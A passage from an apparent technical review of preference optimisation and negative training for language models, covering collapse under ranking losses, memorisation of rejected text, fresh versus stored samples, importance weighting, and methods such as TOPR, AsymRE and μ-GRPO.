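max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x))

In the opening example the shortfall is 5, but it would be zero if the chosen response had gained probability. DPO-Positive therefore interferes less than a likelihood term, but it needs a reference model and gives no extra push to a chosen response that is already above its starting probability.

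### A shift that ranking losses barely penalise

Displacement can also end in collapse. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations by how serious their consequences would be. The trained model scored the best response highest in 99.5 per cent of 600 unseen lists. But when it generated text, almost every sample repeated the fragment "textt", which the original model had given very low probability.

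Much of the difference between the final hidden states of the trained and original models was a single vector b, nearly the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. Adding b to the hidden state changes the logit of each token v by w_v · b, where w_v is the token's output embedding. This can make both responses much less likely while hardly changing the difference between their log-probabilities, which is the only thing a ranking loss depends on. In four runs that collapsed, adding b alone to the original model lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both kinds of response, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

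As b grows, it may raise another token's logit above that of the token the original model preferred. The tokens that overtook the preferred one typically started 17 to 39 logits behind, so this differs from squeezing, which favours tokens that are already likely. They were often rare tokens with long output vectors, because a long vector tends to have a larger dot product with b. But on UltraFeedback, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf".

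Further tests show that the shift causes the collapse. Adding b to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse on every test prompt, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of b's effect from the collapsed model's logits reduced degenerate output from 100 per cent to zero on 60 prompts.

Li and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the basic training length. Twelve of them settled on a single token, and the other two mostly cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash".

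These results come from a loss that keeps pushing the two responses apart until the gap between them is unusually large. Like SimPO, it uses the average log-probability per token, but with β = 0.12 instead of SimPO's usual 2 or more. Its gradient fades only when the gap reaches about 5/β, or 42 per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so with β = 0.1 and responses of 182 tokens, its gradient fades at a gap of 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token. The table compares losses using Llama-2-7B and UltraFeedback, with a reward model judging the wins.

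| Loss | Training length | Gap per token at which the push fades | Degenerate samples | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

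DPO did not collapse, but the per-token loss did, even with a reference model added. This supports the view that DPO is stable because its push against rejected samples fades early. SimPO did much worse here than in the tests by Meng and colleagues, partly because these runs began with a model without instruction tuning. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, SimPO won 63 per cent of comparisons at the basic length but only 34 per cent at three times that length.

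Ranking accuracy did not reveal these problems. Across 17 training runs of Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write worse responses according to an outside reward model. The rank correlation was −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model. This does not show that better ranking itself harms the text, because the runs used very different losses and much of the correlation comes from the differences between them. Tripling the length of DPO training, for example, changed ranking accuracy only from 63 to 64 per cent and the win rate from 68 to 66 per cent.

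### Treating the symptom or the cause

Likelihood terms can prevent visible collapse without stopping the shift in probability. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the driving lists for three times the basic length. With a likelihood term, only 2 per cent of samples were degenerate, but one rare token still received 71 per cent of the probability that other tokens had lost. With DPO-Positive, the figures were 24 and 81 per cent. When a likelihood term prevents immediate collapse, the rare token can instead take over at positions after the end of the answer, where the term has no influence.

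Their own remedy subtracts the average shift, b, from the hidden states of the rejected responses before computing the ranking loss, so a larger shift no longer helps to lower their scores. It keeps the likelihood term and also penalises the length of b, b's largest effects on the logits, or both. On the driving lists, it prevented any token from taking over in four base models at up to three times the basic length. At most about 12 per cent of samples were degenerate, and the models still ranked 94 to 96 per cent of unseen pairs correctly.

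The remedy requires comparison with the original model during training, and the researchers tuned its penalty strengths only on the driving data. It also only partly worked when two OLMo models were trained for six times the basic length, because the freed probability shifted in ways it did not prevent. An additional penalty prevented these shifts in OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began to repeat groups of related words.

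On UltraFeedback, the likelihood term seems to matter more than controlling the shift. A model trained with the likelihood term alone won 64 per cent of comparisons with the original model, and one trained with the full remedy won 65 per cent. A model trained without the likelihood term, but with the shift subtracted and its effect on the logits penalised, won only 17 per cent. Plain DPO models won 66 to 68 per cent, so developers who use DPO at ordinary settings have little to gain from the remedy. The remedy is more relevant to losses that keep pushing down rejected responses for longer, such as those that rank several responses.

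### What a model learns from rejected text

Even when training makes a rejected text less likely, the model may learn its content. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26. The small model Pythia-160M first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then used DPO to train it to prefer new random passwords to 2,560 particular ones, each of which appeared 60 times as a rejected response. The rejected passwords followed no pattern, so the model had to memorise them to make them less likely than other random passwords.

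In the last stage, Roger trained the model to write 95 per cent of the rejected passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5 per cent appeared only as rejected responses after "regular". Yet at one point in this stage, the model gave their tokens a probability after "reverse" averaging 13 per cent above chance. It had partly extended what it learned about the other rejected passwords to this 5 per cent.

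The model was still far from reciting the passwords. The increase raised the probability per token from about 3.8 per cent, which is chance, to about 4.3 per cent. Over 16 tokens, this made a password about seven times as likely as chance, but the probability was still less than one in 10²¹. Roger measured the effect at its peak, but random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance, and the result was statistically significant over eight runs.

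The effect disappeared without the two prefixes, or if Roger did not freeze half of the network during the DPO stage. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the rejected passwords.

The experiment therefore shows that such learning is possible, but not that it is common. The learning matters most when rejected responses contain something secret, such as a leaked password or a security flaw. Roger notes that a user who can read the model's logits might also recover memorised text by looking for tokens with abnormally low logits.

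## Why fresh samples make negative training work better

Training only on wrong answers can improve a model considerably if the model has just written them. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and an automatic checker compared the final answers with the known ones. Training made the wrong solutions less likely and ignored the correct ones. The model then wrote new solutions for the next round.

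Other runs used only the correct solutions, or used both correct and incorrect ones with GRPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows pass@k, the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. AMC, like AIME, is an American mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC 2023, k = 1 | AMC 2023, k = 256 |
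|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, training on wrong solutions brought single-attempt accuracy within a point of GRPO and PPO. It also kept the model's output about as varied as before and preserved the range of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, which shrank when training used only correct solutions. On AIME, the gain at 256 attempts came from solving only two more of the test's 30 problems.

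A second model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on its own wrong solutions without its long reasoning stage. Its MATH accuracy reached 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it scored with long reasoning. As with Negative Self-Distillation, much of the gain may therefore come from an ability the model already had.

The experiments mainly used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. Fresh samples make negative training safer, but performance still declined noticeably when training on wrong solutions continued for hundreds of steps. Adding the correct solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline, and this version scored 76.6 per cent on MATH.

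### How the push fades

At the first update on a new batch, the loss that Zhu and colleagues used lowers the logit of a token with probability p by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Minimising log p does the same, so their loss is no gentler. The two methods differ mainly in how often training pushes down a given response.

A bad response y appears in a fresh sample with probability π(y|x). Its average push is therefore:

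π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(y|x)

The two sides are equal because the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that, with fresh samples, as the response disappears from the model's output, it also disappears from the training data. A stored response returns in every epoch with the full gradient ∇log π(y|x). The table compares fresh and stored responses in the simplified case where each response has its own logit.

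| Probability of the bad response | Push from a stored copy, per pass | Average push from a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

For rare responses, the last column almost matches the push from the unlikelihood penalty. That penalty is useless on a whole long response, but sampling avoids the problem because training works even if the model never repeats a particular wrong response. If 40 per cent of the model's solutions to a problem are wrong, eight samples contain about three wrong ones, and each receives a full-strength push. When the error rate falls to 4 per cent, only about one in every three or four sets of eight samples contains a wrong solution.

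Fresh samples also protect ordinary language. Suppose the comma in the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.99, has no effect on whether the answer is correct. The model writes the comma 99 per cent of the time, and each time the solution is wrong, the update lowers the comma's logit by 0.01. It writes another token 1 per cent of the time, and if the solution is wrong, the update raises the comma's logit by 0.99. On average the two effects cancel, because 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99. A stored response contains the comma every time it is used, so nothing offsets the downward push.

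### A verdict on whatever gains probability

Fresh samples and a checker also help move the freed probability to correct solutions. Every solution is either correct or wrong, so the total probabilities of the two groups sum to one. On average, training on fresh wrong solutions lowers the total probability of wrong solutions and therefore raises that of correct ones. If pushing down one wrong solution makes gibberish more likely, the gibberish appears in later samples and the checker rejects it too, whereas a fixed dataset has no label for it.

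Therefore, if every update uses new samples, training only on wrong solutions has the same average gradient as training only on correct ones. The two runs in the table must differ because training departed from this ideal. Each batch contained a limited number of solutions and was used for four updates, and a clipping rule limited how far each update could go. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to updates that make the sampled correct solutions more likely and other correct solutions less likely.

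### Importance weights and clipping

Training only on fresh samples is slow because the model must write new responses after every update. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) note in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that in tasks such as coding or web browsing, a reward can take minutes or hours to arrive. Developers therefore reuse samples from an earlier version of the model, which researchers call the behaviour policy and write as μ.

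Importance weights correct for the difference. Training multiplies the gradient for each stored response by:

w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

The behaviour policy produced y with probability μ(y|x), so the average push is μ(y|x) · w · ∇log π(y|x), which equals π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), the same as with fresh samples. The push on a stored bad response now fades as the model stops producing it.

The correction is exact only on average, and the weights can be extreme. The weight of a 100-token response falls to about 0.00003 if each token becomes 10 per cent less likely, and rises to nearly 14,000 if each becomes 10 per cent more likely. With a weight that large, one bad response can dominate an update, so developers limit the weights. The table shows how hard different methods push down a bad response when the whole response is treated as a single action.

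| Current probability divided by original probability | No weight | Importance weight | Weight truncated at 1 | PPO clipping | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.67 |

Truncating the weights at 1 removes the very large ones but still lets the push fade as the ratio falls. PPO clipping, with the usual limit of 0.2, stops the push once the ratio falls below 0.8. This is safe, but it leaves little of an old batch useful. In language models, PPO and GRPO usually apply clipping to each token separately. Zhu and colleagues also used clipping, so their experiment combined fresh samples with a limit on the push.

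According to *ASymPO* (2026), the behaviour policy also puts good and bad responses on a common scale, which keeps their contributions to the loss in balance. Without the behaviour policy as a reference and the clipping, one kind of response can outweigh the other and make training unstable.

### An earlier test of freshness and negative gradients

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had already found that using fresh samples and pushing down bad responses each improve on offline likelihood training, and that the two work better together.

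One experiment tested the effect of freshness. Each update used 64 responses, but the model wrote between 64 and 256 at a time. When it wrote 64, every update used new responses, but when it wrote 256, the last of the four updates used responses from a model three updates old. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results on a task that rewarded short answers, which the model rarely wrote. Freshness made little difference on a task that rewarded answers close to the average length of 203 tokens.

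Fresher samples also helped reward-weighted regression, which never pushes any response down, so the benefit was not specific to negative training. One reason is that fresh samples let the model build on its latest improvements.

To test the effect of pushing down rejected responses, Tajwar and colleagues compared offline DPO with fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. DPO did better when the rewarded answers were far from the model's usual ones, and on two general preference datasets. When the rewarded answers were already typical, the two methods performed about equally. A version of DPO that trained on new pairs from the current model did best on the two length tasks where the best answers were unusual.

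These language model tests do not show that unpaired negatives help offline. DPO supplies a preferred partner for each rejected response, and its push fades. Tajwar and colleagues tested direct log-probability minimisation only on a toy problem, with a 0.9-million-parameter model that wrote sequences of ten tokens. The loss raised the best of ten responses and lowered the log-probability of the others:

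L = −log π(y_best|x) + β Σ log π(y_other|x)

Adding the second term improved the results substantially. But the loss could quickly become unstable and fall toward minus infinity, so the training pushed down a response only while its probability was above a threshold. Even this small example needed that threshold, as well as a good response alongside the one being pushed down.

### Letting the push on stored failures taper off

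Le Roux and colleagues tested several ways to learn from stored samples. Their method, TOPR, modifies REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward. TOPR gives correct responses a weight of 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and gives wrong ones the importance weight truncated at 1:

- A correct response contributes R ∇log π(y|x).
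- A wrong response contributes min(1, π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) · R ∇log π(y|x).

Here R is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. The asymmetry is there so that a correct solution that has become improbable still receives a strong upward push. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight on wrong responses can fall to zero. If that weight has any positive minimum, the objective has no upper limit.

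In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, about 120,000 in total. The model then trained once through this fixed collection, with no KL term. The methods behaved very differently:

- Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its output on test problems did not contain an answer in the required form.
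- PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range.
- DPO improved the model but stayed well below TOPR.
- TOPR kept improving and was the only one of the four to reduce invalid answers significantly.

Training without the wrong solutions was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. Stored failures can therefore improve accuracy beyond what correct solutions achieve alone. But the model had written these failures itself shortly before, and training always included correct solutions.

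With the default settings, ordinary importance weights performed as well as TOPR's truncated ones. Truncation mattered once Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong solutions from about 33 to 60 per cent and relaxed a separate limit on the size of each update. Ordinary importance weights then made the model worse, with 31 per cent of its solutions badly reasoned, compared with 12 per cent for the original model. TOPR also did worse than before but still improved on the original model.

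When the push was limited, a large share of failures was useful, and accuracy peaked when correct solutions had only about 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight. Le Roux and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of sampling and training in which they kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for a random selection. The same selection helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

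### Giving failures less weight

AsymRE, a method from Arnal and colleagues, uses no importance weights. It weights each sample by its reward minus a number V, called the baseline. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a success gets a weight of 1 − V and a failure gets −V. The method therefore trains only on successes when V is 0 and only on failures when V is 1.

The baseline V doesn't change the average update when samples are fresh, for the same reason that the pushes on the comma cancel, but it does change what the model learns from stored samples. Arnal and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which every response has its own logit. If V is below the average reward of the behaviour policy, which generated the stored samples, training settles on a distribution at least as good as that policy. If V reaches that average, the distribution usually shrinks to a single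 response.

The four-response example illustrates the theorem. Suppose the base model wrote the samples and the reviewer rejects only the bad response, so the average reward is 0.50. Applying the formula from the proof gives these end points:

| Baseline V | Good | Bad | Mediocre | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
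| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of V = 0, training reaches the rescaled distribution. A higher baseline concentrates probability on the accepted response that was most common in the data. In this example that response is the good one, but only by luck, because the reviewer gave all three accepted responses the same reward.

With V = 1, training uses only the stored rejections, and the end point depends on the starting probabilities. In this example, the good response eventually gets all the probability because it starts as the most likely of the three responses that training does not push down. If the good response and gibberish swapped starting probabilities, gibberish would eventually get all the probability instead.

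Arnal and colleagues conclude that training on another policy's samples should give more weight to successes than to failures, because the current model may be unlikely to make the same mistakes. They report that experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B support a low baseline, which shifts weight toward successes, but warn that a very low one slows learning.

Lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding likelihood training on every stored response, good or bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret it as this added training, which pulls the model toward the policy that generated the data. The pull partly cancels the downward push on failed responses, so AsymRE gains stability by learning less from them.

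*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. AsymRE averaged 48.4 per cent and GRPO averaged 46.4. AsymRE scored higher on four of the benchmarks but lower on the three sets of AMC and AIME problems.

The advice to favour successes seems to conflict with TOPR's best results, which came from giving most of the weight to failures. A baseline equal to the average reward gives successes and failures equal total weight, so TOPR's best setting corresponds to a baseline above the average, where AsymRE's theory predicts collapse. TOPR's importance weights can explain why it avoids collapse, because they weaken the push on each failure as that failure becomes less likely. AsymRE has no such weakening.

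### Tokens after an unlikely opening

Clipping, which limits the push on each token, can still fail when the samples are very old. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and used each batch of samples for 1,024 updates instead of the usual four or so. With the standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training was stable but levelled off early because clipping removed much of the signal. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

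Before the collapse, tokens in below-average responses became much less likely than when the model wrote them. Tian and colleagues called such a token a trigger if its probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. They then removed different parts of the below-average responses from the loss:

| Tokens removed from the loss | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| The trigger tokens | Collapse |
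| The other tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

Most of the damage therefore came from the tokens after the trigger. GRPO multiplies the push on each token by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, so it barely pushes down a trigger that has already become unlikely. But a later token can keep a ratio near 1, because the model may still give it a similar probability after the same text. GRPO then pushes that token down at almost full strength, even though the model would hardly ever write the text that leads to it.

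The correct importance weight includes the whole opening. For the token at position t, it is the product of the ratios of all tokens up to that point:

w_t = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_t

Here ρ_i is the current probability of token i divided by its original probability. Suppose a trigger has a ratio of 0.0001, the next token has a ratio of 0.9 and all earlier ratios are 1. The correct weight for the next token is 0.00009, but GRPO uses 0.9, which is 10,000 times too large. Fresh samples avoid this error because the model has just written the opening itself.

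The remedy, μ-GRPO, removes any below-average response from the loss as soon as it contains a trigger. It keeps the wide clipping range and collects new samples only four times in 4,096 updates, while standard GRPO does so 1,024 times. On mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy for four of five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average. Old rejected samples can remain useful for a long time if training discards the ones the model has moved away from.

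### Whether freshness itself makes the difference

None of these experiments isolates the effect of freshness on training with bad responses alone. Unlike the unlearning runs that collapsed under gradient ascent, the runs by Zhu and colleagues used not only fresh samples but also mathematics problems with checkable answers, a model that could already solve most of them, a checker that judged every new solution, and clipping. Any of these other differences could account for part of the success.

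Tajwar and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of freshness, because they varied the age of the samples while keeping the size of each update fixed. But their losses also raised the probability of good responses. Le Roux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed how the samples were weighted, which shows that a fading push can prevent collapse without new samples. They also trained on correct solutions, as did Tian and colleagues.

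Fresh samples may also work better partly because a model's own errors are usually plausible, whereas a stored collection may contain errors the model would never make. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A fixed dataset could share this advantage if its errors were carefully chosen to be plausible.

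A direct test would train three copies of one model on only wrong solutions, starting with the same set and using the same loss. The first copy would keep training on that set, the second would use the same set with importance weights, and the third would replace the set with new wrong solutions after every update. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of letting the push fade, and comparing the last two would measure what new samples add beyond that.
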